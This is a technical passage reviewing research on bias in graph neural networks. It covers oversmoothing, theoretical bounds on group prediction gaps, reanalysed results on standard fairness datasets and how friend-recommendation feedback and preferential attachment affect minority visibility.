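| 65% | 84% | 89% | 84% | 77% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| 90% | 84% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Group information peaks after one round of averaging with a 65% share and after two rounds with a 70% share. In a strongly divided network it grows for longer, but not without limit.

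The eventual loss of differences between nodes is called oversmoothing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, explain it as a contest between two effects. Averaging with people from one's own group removes noise, which they call denoising. Averaging with people from the other group pulls the groups together, which they call mixing. In a two-block graph with equal groups, if people do not count their own value, $n$ rounds multiply the distance between the means by

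$$\left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^n$$

In a network of $N$ people, averaging cannot reduce the noise below $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its original level, because each average covers at most $N$ people. With 1,000 people, ten neighbours each and a same-group share of 90%, each round shrinks the distance between the group averages to 9/11 of its previous value if people include their own value in the average. After 18 rounds, the distance is so small that the groups are harder to tell apart than before any averaging, even if the noise has reached its minimum.

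Denoising depends on each round of averaging reaching new people, and in most social networks a few rounds reach nearly everybody. Wu and colleagues show that denoising stops after on the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ rounds in a graph of $N$ nodes. They estimate about 8 rounds for a million nodes, but natural logarithms give about 5, so the formula is only a rough guide.

This casts some doubt on one of the edge types that Lu and colleagues identify as amplifiers. They target same-group edges that are attached to well-connected people or belong to triangles, arguing that triangles reinforce homophilous feedback loops. Triangles help keep values within a group, but they also lead back to the same few people, so they cancel less noise than ties to new members of the group would. After two rounds, Ana's value combines only four people's features, since her two friends are also friends with each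 other. Lu and colleagues present the rule as a way to decide which edges to filter, and they don't assume that all triangles carry bias.

A common way to limit oversmoothing is to mix a fraction $\alpha$ of each person's original features back in at every round. Wu and colleagues show that the distance between the groups then settles at a fixed level instead of vanishing. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and a same-group share of 90%, it settles at 36% of the original distance. A difference in features between sensitive groups therefore persists however many layers the model has. Mixing in the original features also leaves more noise. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, such models held up better with many layers, but their best performance was worse on large or strongly divided graphs.

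### What recent theory has changed

Oversmoothing matters less for fairness in practice than its prominence in the literature suggests. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tested four types of GNN with 2 to 64 layers on standard benchmarks. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, a standard GNN had an accuracy of 77.1% with 2 layers and 31.9% with 16. A model designed to avoid oversmoothing had an accuracy of 76.3% with both 2 and 64 layers. Preventing this drop in accuracy therefore kept deep models usable but did not make them better than shallow ones. Kormann and colleagues suspect that most of the relevant information lies within a few steps of a node.

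Practitioners thus have little reason to build deep models. Jiang, Lin, Lu and their colleagues all use two-layer GNNs in their fairness experiments, as do Song and Palanisamy. In a network as divided as Pokec, averaging is still removing noise faster than it merges the groups after two rounds, so practitioners can't rely on oversmoothing to erase region or age from such a model.

Group information can survive many rounds of averaging. Part of the noise that remains is an error shared by every node, because all values drift towards the same random number. Wu and colleagues count this error as noise, but a classifier that learns its cut-off from the same network can adjust for it. *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024) examines averaging with this shared component removed. In a two-block graph, performance improves exponentially with each round up to a point, after which further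 rounds neither help nor hurt.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) explain this more generally in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* by treating averaging as a low-pass filter. Any set of values on a network is a sum of patterns, and the less a pattern changes along the edges, the more slowly averaging shrinks it. In a divided network, the pattern "high in group A, low in group B" changes only across the few mixed edges, so it is among the slowest to disappear. After several rounds, most of what remains may therefore be the group difference. If the network has no mixed edges, that difference never disappears.

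Pérez-Peralta and colleagues define a system as fair if the difference between the groups' average outputs tends to zero over time. This is again a distance between means, and a network with a few edges between groups could meet the definition in the limit while group membership could still be inferred at every depth a practitioner would use. They also note that other researchers have found network structure both amplifying and mitigating bias, and they consider how to reconcile these findings an open question.

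The usual measure of oversmoothing, the Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared differences between neighbours' vectors. If everyone has the same number of ties, plain averaging lowers it in every round, whether the groups are becoming easier or harder to tell apart, so it is not very informative about sensitive attributes. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (Guan and Shi, 2025) proposes a family of finer measures. By these measures, GNNs that learn how much weight to give each neighbour also oversmooth.

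Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, distinguish two versions of Dirichlet energy, with and without a correction for each node's number of ties. Each is valid only for a GNN that averages in the matching way. This matters for group information because many GNNs give less weight to neighbours with many ties. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) explains that the pattern that dominates such a model after many rounds is proportional to $\sqrt{1+d_i}$, where $d_i$ is a node's number of ties. The corrected energy of this pattern is zero, even though the nodes' values still differ.

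If one group has fewer ties than the other, this final pattern still separates the groups. In the 90/10 school, minority students have about 3 friends on average and majority students about 9, so the ratio of their values would typically be about 2.1 to 3.2. Averaging would by then have completely erased the original features, but a student's number of friends would still be evidence of their group.

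## From group information to unequal predictions

A model can hold clear information about people's groups and still treat the groups alike. Group information changes decisions only if the model's final step, the classifier, gives it weight. Training gives it weight mainly when the training labels differ between the groups.

### When a classifier uses the group

Suppose a lender's model has one number $x$ for each applicant, which reflects whether they would repay. Its mean is $+m$ for people who would and $-m$ for people who would not, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The model also knows each applicant's group, as a GNN nearly does in a strongly divided network. If a share $\pi_g$ of group $g$ would repay, the best estimate of the log-odds is

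$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{repays})}{\Pr(\text{does not repay})} = 2mx + \log\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

Group membership enters only through the second term. If the same share of both groups would repay, that term is the same for everyone, so knowing the group makes no difference. The table gives the gaps in percentage points when the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay.

| Share who would repay (group A, group B) | Evidence about repayment | Parity and opportunity gap, group hidden | Parity and opportunity gap, group known |
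|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | strong ($m$ = 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 60%, 40% | strong ($m$ = 1) | 14 and 0 | 23 and 10 |
| 60%, 40% | weak ($m$ = 0.5) | 8 and 0 | 35 and 28 |

The 14-point parity gap in the second row arises even without group information, because more members of group A would repay. Knowing the group adds an opportunity gap, because a reliable member of group B needs better evidence than a reliable member of group A. In the third row, the evidence about individuals is weaker, so predictions depend more on the group, and the parity gap of 35 points exceeds the true difference of 20.

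Predictions can differ between groups even when the labels do not differ in the population, because a chance difference in the training data can be enough. In the artificial networks of Loveland and colleagues, labels and groups were independent and the features reflected only the group. GNNs that average each person's features with their neighbours' still treated the groups differently, especially in neighbourhoods where one group dominated. A likely reason is chance differences in the training labels. With 500 training nodes split evenly between two groups, the groups' label rates typically differ by four or five percentage points, and a classifier with little other evidence will learn that difference.

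### An upper limit on the gap

Kariotakis and Konar prove how large the difference between groups can become for a given classifier. Let $\mathbf{h}_v$ be the final vector of person $v$. The classifier computes $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_v+\mathbf{b}$ and turns the result into probabilities with the softmax function. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between the mean vectors of any two groups, and $\mathbf{C}_k$ the covariance matrix of the vectors in group $k$, which describes their spread. For a yes-or-no label, the groups' average predicted probabilities $\bar p_k$ and $\bar p_\ell$ satisfy

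$$\max_{k,\ell}|\bar p_k-\bar p_\ell| \;\le\; \frac{L}{\sqrt2}\left(\|\mathbf{W}\|_2\,\delta + 2\max_k\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}_k\mathbf{W}^\top)}\right)$$

Here $L = 1/2$ limits how steeply softmax can change, $\|\mathbf{W}\|_2$ is the most the weights can stretch a vector, and the square root is the spread of the classifier's raw scores within a group.

The proof bounds the difference between the two groups' average predictions in three steps. The first step compares the average prediction for group $k$ with the prediction at that group's mean vector. The second compares the predictions at the mean vectors of groups $k$ and $\ell$, where the probabilities can differ by at most $L\|\mathbf{W}\|_2\delta$. The third compares the prediction at group $\ell$'s mean vector with the average prediction for group $\ell$. The first and third steps account for the spread of vectors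 within each group, because the average of a nonlinear function can differ from the function's value at the average.

For example, a raw score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. If everyone in group A scores 2, while half of group B scores 0 and the other half scores 4, both groups have the same mean score. But the average probability in group B is only 74%, so a gap of 14 points remains. When the model predicts a quantity, such as income, with a linear final step, there is no curve, so the spread term disappears and equal group means guarantee equal average predictions.

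An earlier bound, which Kose and Shen derived for FairGAT, has a spread term that grows with the square root of the number of nodes, about 260 for Pokec-z. The bound can therefore exceed 100 percentage points, where it is uninformative. Kariotakis and Konar prove that their bound is never looser than this one when the network has at least as many nodes as classes.

For link prediction, they bound the gap in average scores between same-group and mixed pairs:

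$$\tfrac14\,Q\,\|\boldsymbol\Sigma\|_2\left(2\delta+\sum_k(2\alpha_k+w_k)\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{C}_k)}\right)$$

where $Q$ is an upper limit on the length of any person's vector, $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ is the matrix that the model uses to compare two vectors, $\alpha_k$ is the share of same-group pairs that lie in group $k$, and $w_k$ depends on the share of mixed pairs that involve group $k$. With two equal groups, both spreads have a weight of 2. With a 90/10 split, the weight is about 3 for the majority and 1 for the minority, because nearly all same-group pairs consist of two majority members.

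### Why less spread can mean larger gaps

The bound falls when the spread within groups falls, even though groups become easier to tell apart when averaging removes noise. These results are compatible because the bound is a worst case for average probabilities, whereas a lender usually turns probabilities into decisions. Suppose the groups' raw scores have means of +0.1 and −0.1, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is above 50%.

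| Spread within each group | Upper limit on the gap in average probability | Actual gap in average probability | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| 0.1 | 10 points | 5 points | 68 points |
| 0.01 | 5.5 points | 5 points | 100 points |

Reducing the spread lowers the bound on the gap in average probability but hardly affects the gap itself. The gap in decisions, however, grows until the lender approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. Less spread is harmless only if the groups have the same mean, because everybody then ends up close to the same point. Kariotakis and Konar state that their result for node classification covers a "soft" version of the parity gap, but their node classification experiments report the gap in decisions, to which the bound does not apply.

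The limit also depends on the weights $\mathbf{W}$ that training produces. With a single feature, it is proportional to the distance between the group means plus twice the noise. In the earlier example with ten neighbours and a same-group share of 90%, averaging therefore lowers the limit by 44% if the weights stay the same. If training makes the weights 1.8 times as large, the limit returns to its original value.

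### Six graphs with and without their edges

Enyan Dai and Suhang Wang introduced the Pokec and NBA graphs to this field in 2021 with FairGNN, the method they proposed in *Say No to the Discrimination*. Kariotakis and Konar still cite that paper as evidence that message passing amplifies bias in node classification. In a later paper, Qian, Wang and colleagues reran FairGNN and tested how much the usual datasets can show about fairness.

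Qian and colleagues trained a no-graph model and a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN, on each of six graphs. The table gives each model's average results over five training runs with different random initial weights. The ± figures show the variation between runs, but don't include variation from which people were in the test set. Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points.

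| Graph | Accuracy, no graph | Accuracy, GCN | Parity gap, no graph | Parity gap, GCN | Opportunity gap, no graph | Opportunity gap, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.18 ± 1.06 | 69.36 ± 0.21 | 2.76 ± 0.72 | 4.76 ± 1.00 | 1.90 ± 0.96 | 5.05 ± 1.11 |
| Pokec-n | 67.42 ± 0.36 | 70.15 ± 0.46 | 6.57 ± 1.14 | 7.84 ± 0.76 | 8.67 ± 0.97 | 11.64 ± 1.12 |
| NBA | 67.32 ± 0.56 | 72.02 ± 0.70 | 4.00 ± 0.92 | 2.03 ± 0.86 | 0.78 ± 0.44 | 3.32 ± 1.49 |
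| German | 71.36 ± 1.35 | 71.52 ± 1.17 | 7.25 ± 6.35 | 36.67 ± 11.62 | 3.28 ± 3.16 | 28.78 ± 9.54 |
| Bail | 88.13 ± 0.62 | 84.49 ± 1.26 | 0.76 ± 0.54 | 7.43 ± 0.91 | 4.42 ± 0.33 | 4.31 ± 0.96 |
| Credit | 76.91 ± 1.94 | 73.58 ± 0.84 | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 11.47 ± 1.56 | 1.78 ± 3.56 | 9.61 ± 1.63 |

About 95% of friendships in Pokec connect users from the same region, yet the edges add only 2.0 points to the parity gap on Pokec-z and 1.3 on Pokec-n. They add about 3 points to the opportunity gap on each.

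A likely reason is that the labels hardly depend on region. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measured the correlation between group and label in smaller samples of both graphs and found about 0.03, so the share of users with a positive label differs by about 3 percentage points between regions. A classifier with access to every user's region therefore gains little by using it to predict their field of work.

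On the NBA graph, the parity gap falls by 2 points. The graph has only about 107 overseas players, so a test set with a quarter to a half of all players includes between 27 and 54 of them. Changing a single prediction moves their rate of positive predictions by two to four points, so the fall is too small to interpret.

### Graphs built from similar records

The parity gap grows most on German, Credit and Bail, whose edges link similar records rather than represent social ties. Qian and colleagues argue that such edges mostly repeat what the features already contain. The accuracy results support this, since the GCN is no more accurate than the no-graph model on German and is less accurate on the other two.

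The next table shows what the edges of the six graphs follow. The values for German, Bail and Credit are based on the counts of people and edges published by Qian and colleagues. Those for Pokec and the NBA are based on the group and label shares from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, and are calculated as if everyone had the same number of ties. The difference in true labels is the parity gap that an error-free classifier would have.

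| Graph | Difference in true labels between the groups | Assortativity by sensitive attribute | Assortativity by label | Change in parity gap with edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3 points | 0.91 | 0.17 | +2.0 points |
| Pokec-n | 3 points | 0.90 | 0.17 | +1.3 points |
| NBA | 3 points | 0.29 | −0.03 | −2.0 points |
| German | 7.5 points | 0.52 | 0.05 | +29.4 points |
| Credit | 5.6 points | 0.56 | 0.13 | +9.2 points |
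| Bail | 7.5 points | 0.04 | 0.50 | +6.7 points |

Loveland and colleagues found that 75% of edges in the full Pokec-n graph join users with the same label, compared with 59% in the smaller sample, so the full graph may be more informative about the label than the table suggests.

The German graph combines the conditions that made the lender's model most unequal. Its edges reveal gender but almost nothing about credit risk, men are somewhat more often good risks than women, and the evidence about individuals is weak. About 70% of the clients are good risks, so approving everyone would be nearly as accurate as either model. The GCN's parity gap of 37 points is about five times the true difference between men's and women's rates of good risk.

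Part of the jump on German arises because the no-graph model rejected few people, which left little room for a gap. Its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of positive predictions, imply that it rated about 92% of the clients as good risks, compared with about 72% for the GCN.

On Credit, the no-graph model appears to have predicted in four of the five runs that nobody would default. That prediction has an accuracy of 77.88%, an F1 score of 87.56 and no parity or opportunity gap. If the fifth run had an accuracy of 73.0%, an F1 score of 81.4 and a parity gap of 11.3 points, the averages and margins would match the published 76.91 ± 1.94, 86.32 ± 2.48 and 2.26 ± 4.51 to within rounding. The opportunity gap fits the same pattern. In that fifth run, the no-graph model's parity gap would be almost the same as the GCN's 11.47. The apparent effect of the edges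 on Credit would then come mostly from comparing the GCN with a model that usually gave everyone the same prediction.

Bail is different because its edges correlate with the label but hardly with race. Adding the edges raises the parity gap from 0.76 to 7.43 points, almost exactly the true difference between the groups, and does not change the opportunity gap. These figures give little reason to think the edges carried racial information into the predictions.

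### Gaps that come from better predictions, or from better predictions for some

Qian and colleagues also built two graphs from Twitter in which the edges are real follows. One contains 3,508 American basketball and baseball players, and the model predicts each player's sport from their tweets and ties, with race as the sensitive attribute. About 92% of the white players in the data play baseball, compared with 7% of the Black players. Adding the edges raises accuracy from 67% to 95% and the parity gap from 30 points to 81. But a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of about 85 points, and the opportunity gap falls from 9.0 to 3.5. By parity alone, this would be the worst case of structural bias in the paper, but most of the increase comes from the model learning who plays which sport.

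The other Twitter graph has 6,951 users who work in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute. About 49% of the men and 16% of the women are in computer science. Using the edges raises accuracy from 78.6% to 81.7%, the parity gap from 21.4 to 25.2 points and the opportunity gap from 13.1 to 16.0 points. The parity gap is still below the true difference of 33 points, but among people with the same true field, the predictions differ more between men and women than they do without the edges. This is closer to what structural bias means, and the increase is about the same size as on Pokec.

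Edges can also widen a gap without the classifier using group membership, if they make one group's labels easier to predict. Qian and colleagues built an artificial network of 5,000 people, with two groups and two labels in equal proportions, so that neither group was more likely to have a positive label. The no-graph model had a parity gap of 1.8 points, and the GCN had a gap of 11.0 points.

The network's edge probabilities explain the difference. On average, people with negative labels in the first group had about 17 neighbours, people with positive labels in the second group had 15, and everyone else had about 11. Averaging over more neighbours reduces noise, so the GCN was right for 95% of the first group's negatives and 92% of the second group's positives, but only 79% of the second group's negatives and about 82% of the first group's positives. These errors raised the second group's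 rate of positive predictions and lowered the first group's. If well-connected people on a real platform are mostly creditworthy in one group and mostly not in the other, their ties could have the same effect.

### How much the set-up matters

Measured parity gaps vary as much between papers as between models with and without edges. The table lists these gaps, in percentage points, for standard GNNs without any fairness method. Lin and colleagues used a two-layer GCN. Kariotakis and Konar used APPNP, which first passes each person's features through a network that doesn't use the graph, then averages the results along the edges.

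| Paper | Model | Pokec-z | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | GCN | 4.76 ± 1.00 | 7.43 ± 0.91 | 11.47 ± 1.56 |
| Lin and colleagues | GCN | 8.86 ± 2.32 | 8.51 ± 0.48 | 17.92 ± 0.50 |
| Kariotakis and Konar | APPNP | 5.2 ± 0.6 | 18.4 ± 0.3 | 3.5 ± 0.7 |

On Pokec-z, the two GCNs have similar accuracy (69.4% and 70.6%), but the gap that Lin and colleagues report is nearly twice as large. Their network was wider, with 128 hidden units per layer against 16, and they did not compare it with a model that ignores the graph. Subtracting Qian and colleagues' 2.76 from Lin and colleagues' 8.86 would therefore not reliably measure how much the edges contribute.

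The gap also depends on the type of GNN. Lin and colleagues tested two other common GNNs on Pokec-z and found gaps of 7.11 points for GraphSAGE and 11.56 for GAT. Loveland and colleagues grouped GNNs by whether they average a person's own vector with the neighbours' vectors or keep it separate. On Pokec-n, the parity gap was about 6 points for designs that average and 1 point for designs that keep it separate, which were also more accurate (69% against 66%).

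Another source of variation is the rule for deciding when to stop training. A model's accuracy and its gaps change from one pass through the data (an epoch) to the next, and researchers must choose which version to report. Qian and colleagues compared three common rules for FairGNN on the NBA graph:

- The fairest epoch among those above a preset accuracy and ranking quality gave an accuracy of 69.0% and an opportunity gap of 1.0 point.
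- The epoch with the lowest error on held-out data gave the same accuracy and an opportunity gap of 16.3 points.
- The epoch that best ranked held-out players gave an accuracy of 47.9% and no gap, because the model predicted a below-median salary for everyone.

The paper that introduced NIFTY chose versions of NIFTY by the second rule and versions of FairGNN by the third, so a difference between the two methods in that paper may come from the different rules.

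Qian and colleagues replaced these rules with their own, which they applied to every model, including the plain ones. Their rule picks the epoch with the smallest sum of the parity and opportunity gaps, among those where three performance measures are each within 5% to 10% of their best values. This makes the comparison consistent, but it favours models that make the same prediction for everybody, because both gaps are then zero. On Credit, predicting that nobody defaults gives good accuracy and a good F1 score, and the third measure depends only on how the model ranks people. This explains why the no-graph model ended up with that prediction in most runs.

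The rule also means that the table of six graphs shows the gaps for the fairest acceptable version of each model. A company that trains for accuracy alone may deploy a version with a larger gap.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues published a broader comparison in June 2026. It covers the NBA graph, samples from the two Pokec graphs, and two graphs that link each person to the ten most similar records, one for German credit clients and one for criminal defendants. Averaged over all five, the parity gap was 8.57 points for a GCN and 8.47 for a neural network that ignores the edges. The GCN's accuracy was 66.4%, and the other network's was 67.4%. Logistic regression, which also ignores the edges, had a larger gap of 11.5 points.

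On average, the edges added a tenth of a point, but the margins are about 10 points or more, and an average can hide an increase on one graph and a fall on another. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also preferred models with a parity gap below 20 points when they chose settings, which removes some of the cases where edges might do the most harm.

### People in unusual neighbourhoods

An average over a whole network can also hide unequal treatment of people whose ties differ from everyone else's. Loveland and Koutra studied this using local homophily, measured as the share of a person's neighbours who have the same label. Because this measure uses labels, their results concern a mismatch between a person's neighbourhood and the rest of the data rather than linking bias.

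Loveland and Koutra used three networks. In Pokec, the models predicted a user's occupational group, and in a Facebook network from an American university they predicted a student's major, both with gender as the sensitive attribute. The third network joined contributors to a crowdsourcing platform, and the models predicted who would be banned, with dominant language (English or another) as the sensitive attribute. For each network, the researchers prepared one test set that resembled the training data and another made up mostly of people whose local homophily was rare in training. They trained seven GNNs, four of which included fairness methods, and subtracted the no-graph model's parity gap from each GNN's.

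On average, the gap for the unusual test set was 13.6 points wider on Pokec and 8.6 points wider on the crowdsourcing network, but 3.4 points narrower on the Facebook network. The two sets of people also differed most in local homophily on Pokec and least on Facebook, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

Loveland and Koutra then rewired the edges to control the mix of neighbours. When most people had neighbours with the same label, the gap between the two groups' predictions was 8.8 points wider among people who did not. When most people had neighbours with other labels, the gap was 5.4 points narrower among those whose neighbours mostly shared their label. A wider gap does not mean that people in unusual neighbourhoods got worse predictions than other people.

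The paper's headline increases of 24% on real data and 30% on rewired data are the largest for any model, and both come from models with fairness methods. The 24% increase comes from a version of FairGNN on Pokec. Its parity gap was 70 points below the no-graph model's on the ordinary test set and 46 points below on the unusual one, so it remained much fairer than the no-graph model. A plain GraphSAGE model went from 15 points below to 8 points above, which is a clearer case of edges adding to a gap. Loveland and Koutra report only the differences from the no-graph model, and that model's own gap may also have changed between the test sets.

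Their Theorem 3.1 aims to explain why the gap depends on local homophily. In its training data, everyone with label 0 belongs to one group and everyone with label 1 to the other. Each person has $d$ neighbours, of whom a share $h$ have the same label. The theorem compares two new people from different groups who both have label 0 and a same-label share of $h+\alpha$. The difference between their scores for the correct label is

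$$\frac{k\,\mu_s^2}{n(\mu_l^2+\mu_s^2)}\times\frac{1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)}{1+d(2h-1)}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ training people have label 0, and $\mu_l$ and $\mu_s$ are the strengths of the label and the group in the features. The steps in the appendix give twice this value, which does not affect the argument.

The formula does not support the text's claim that the difference is nonzero when $\alpha$ is nonzero and grows as $\alpha$ moves away from zero in either direction. At $\alpha$ = 0 the second fraction is 1, but a difference remains because the model has learned to treat the group as evidence about the label. The table shows how the difference changes when people have ten neighbours and the usual same-label share is 80%.

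| Same-label share of the two people's neighbours | Difference in scores, relative to people with the usual share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.57 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.43 |
| 45% | 0 |
| 20% | −0.71 |
| 10% | −1.00 |

Under the formula, people with a somewhat lower share than usual are treated more equally. Below 45% the other group has the advantage, and the difference exceeds the usual one only below 10%. In the rewired networks where most neighbours shared a label, however, the gap widened among people with the opposite mix. The evidence for unequal treatment in unusual neighbourhoods therefore comes from the experiments.

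In Pokec-n, Loveland and colleagues looked only at users with more than 60% of their neighbours in the same region, who make up 98.5% of the network. They found that the gaps between regions grew for users who shared a label with fewer than 40% of their neighbours.

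## Link recommendations and who gets seen

Unlike a model that predicts people's jobs, a friend recommender changes who is friends with whom. The platform trains a link predictor on existing ties, shows each user the strangers with the highest scores, and adds a tie whenever a user accepts a recommendation. The next version of the model then trains on a network that the previous version helped build.

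Ranking can make friend suggestions favor a student's own group more than existing friendships do. In the evenly split school of 1,000 students, same-group pairs are friends with probability 1% and mixed pairs with probability 0.25%, so 80% of friendships stay within a group. A predictor that has learned only these two rates ranks every stranger from a student's own group above everyone from the other group, so if it shows each student ten names, all ten come from the student's own group. If half of new friendships come from these suggestions and the other half form as before, 90% of new friendships stay within a group.

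Real recommenders also use common friends, which mixes the groups somewhat. In this school, a random friend of a random friend belongs to the student's own group 68% of the time.

### The dyadic parity gap

Fairness measures for link prediction compare pairs of people. The dyadic parity gap is the difference between the rate at which a model predicts ties for same-group pairs and the rate for mixed pairs. Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, write it as

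$$\Delta_{DP} = \big|\Pr(\hat{e}_{uv}=1 \mid s_u = s_v) - \Pr(\hat{e}_{uv}=1 \mid s_u \neq s_v)\big|$$

where $\hat{e}_{uv}$ is 1 if the model predicts a tie between $u$ and $v$. Kariotakis and Konar use average predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

A link predictor can make no errors and still have a very large gap. Among Ana, Ben and the others, all 6 same-age pairs are friends, but only 1 of the 9 mixed pairs is. A model that predicted these friendships perfectly would link 100% of same-age pairs and 11% of mixed pairs, a gap of 89 points.

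For a large network in which both groups have equally many ties per person, the gap of a perfect predictor is

$$\Delta_{DP} = \frac{\rho\, r}{W}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that two random people have a tie, $r$ is the assortativity and $W$ is the share of all pairs that belong to the same group. In the evenly split school this gives 0.625% × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.75 points, the difference between 1% and 0.25%. An accurate predictor on a divided network must therefore favour same-group pairs, in direct proportion to the assortativity. The matching opportunity gap counts only pairs who really have a tie, and a perfect predictor has none.

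### Testing predictors on synthetic networks

Marey and colleagues tested how closely such gaps follow the structure of a network. They needed many networks that differed in known ways, so they grew their own, one person at a time. A newcomer $v$ chooses an existing person $u$ with a probability proportional to

$$k_u + \mathbf{1}\{s_u = s_v\}\,(e^{\beta}-1)$$

where $k_u$ is the number of ties $u$ already has. The first term is preferential attachment, the tendency of popular people to attract more ties. The second is a bonus for people from the newcomer's own group, which disappears at $\beta$ = 0. At $\beta$ = 2 the bonus is about 6.4. It raises the weight of someone with 10 ties to 16.4, but that of someone with 100 ties only to 106.4, so homophily mainly affects the choice among less popular people.

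Marey and colleagues fitted the other parameters to three real networks.

| Setting | Real network | Sensitive attribute | Assortativity of the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 1,222 political blogs | Left or right | 0.81 |
| Friendship | 1,034 Facebook users | Gender | 0.06 |
| Collaboration | 860 co-authors on the HAL research archive | Gender, inferred from names | 0.10 |

In the Friendship and Collaboration settings, the newcomer uses the rule to choose one "anchor" and then connects mostly to the anchor's contacts. For each setting, Marey and colleagues combined 32 group sizes with 32 values of $\beta$, for 1,024 networks. They trained three standard link predictors (a GCN, the random-walk method node2vec and a matrix factorisation) on each network to recommend ten new contacts per person. They then trained a random forest to predict each method's fairness scores from their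 measures of network structure.

The structural measures explained more than 90% of the variation in the fairness scores ($R^2 > 0.90$) for every method and setting. Assortativity alone explained 81% to 97% as much. The parity result is expected from the formula above, so part of it comes from the definition of the metric. Fairness scores are also easier to predict when the networks within each batch differ in only two settings, group size and $\beta$.

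The opportunity gap is stronger evidence of a fault in the predictors, because it does not rise with homophily simply by definition. Assortativity alone reached 89% to 97% of the $R^2$ for this gap too. In the Opinion setting, the gap arises partly because random-walk methods stay within one cluster of blogs and miss real ties between clusters.

Marey and colleagues tested whether other structural differences matter at constant assortativity. They took 256 networks per setting, converted every quantity to ranks, and removed the part that assortativity explained, rather than comparing networks of equal assortativity. The parity gap still correlated with whether one group held more of the best-connected positions, how mixed people's contacts were, and how unevenly information spread between groups. For the opportunity gap, the direction of the correlation varied between methods and settings.

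Group size may account for some of the remaining correlation. In a network of 1,000 people with ten ties each and an assortativity of 0.6, the formula gives a perfect predictor a gap of 1.2 points if the groups are equal and 0.73 points if they are split 90/10. Group sizes varied across the 256 networks, and the mix of people's contacts also depends on group size.

### Simulated feedback

A single test on a fixed network cannot show what happens after users accept the suggestions. Perez and colleagues simulated this with three groups. They first let a network grow without a recommender, then used a link predictor to influence whom people met, and retrained some of the predictors halfway through.

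One study measured the share of new interactions expected to fall within groups at current rates, because the share among all past ties changes slowly. For example, if 60% of 10,000 existing ties are within groups and 80% of the next 1,000 are, the overall share rises only to 61.8%.

| Predictor | Within-group share of new interactions, no retraining | With retraining | Dyadic parity gap, no retraining | With retraining |
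|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75% | 80% | 37 points | 43 points |
| node2vec | 63% | 65% | 20 points | 20 points |

Results typically varied by two to four points between runs, so the GCN's increase is probably real, while node2vec's is within that variation. The GCN may have divided the network more because its averaging step gives members of the same group similar representations. The size of the effect also depends on how Perez and colleagues chose to make the simulated users respond to suggestions.

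### When a minority loses rank

Even if a recommender gave same-group and mixed pairs equal chances of being suggested, some people would appear in far more suggestions than others. Platforms often rank people by their number of ties, so a group with few well-connected members has few members near the top of the ranking.

*Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* (Avin, Mathieu and colleagues, 2015) shows how a glass ceiling can form without any difference in merit. In its model, each newcomer picks an existing person with a probability proportional to that person's ties. If the two belong to different groups, the tie forms with probability $\rho_{\text{mix}}$, and if it doesn't form, the newcomer picks again. The paper's example is students choosing supervisors. Because most students are male, a female professor loses much more when some male students avoid her than a male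 professor loses when some female students avoid him. Having fewer students then makes her less likely to attract new ones.

"Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks" proves that a glass ceiling forms in its model of a growing network when there is a minority group, partial homophily and preferential attachment. Among people above a threshold number of ties, the ratio of minority to majority members tends to zero as the network grows and the threshold rises. If any of the three conditions is missing, this strong form of the effect disappears.

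Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2017), in *Visibility of minorities in social networks*, studied a model in which a newcomer chooses person $i$ with a probability proportional to $h k_i$ if they share a group and $(1-h)k_i$ if they do not. When $h$ is at least 0.5, this is equivalent to the model with $\rho_{\text{mix}} = (1-h)/h$. A minority gains rank if $h$ is below 0.5, loses rank if $h$ is between 0.5 and 1, and neither gains nor loses rank if $h$ is exactly 0.5 or 1.

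The table applies their formulas to a minority of 20%. The last column covers people whose number of ties has grown more than tenfold since they joined.

| h | Choice between two equally popular people | Minority's share of all ties | Minority's share of people with tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Other group four times as likely | 41% | 94% |
| 0.5 | Equally likely | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | Own group four times as likely | 16% | 5% |
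| 0.9 | Own group nine times as likely | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | Own group only | 20% | 20% |

At $h$ = 0.8, the minority loses only a fifth of its expected share of ties but three quarters of its expected places near the top, because its early members gain ties more slowly than the majority's. If the network grows a hundredfold, a founding member who started with 10 ties ends up with about 111 in the majority but about 58 in the minority. At $h$ = 1 the groups no longer compete, and each becomes a separate network with its own popular members.

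*Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) proves, for a related model, that a glass ceiling forms only if homophily affects the rich-get-richer step, in which people link to those who are already popular. Homophily among people who choose at random creates no ceiling. In the networks of Marey and colleagues, the same-group bonus doesn't depend on how many ties a person has, so an existing tie attracts newcomers equally well in both groups. Their Opinion networks should therefore have much weaker glass ceilings than those in the table.

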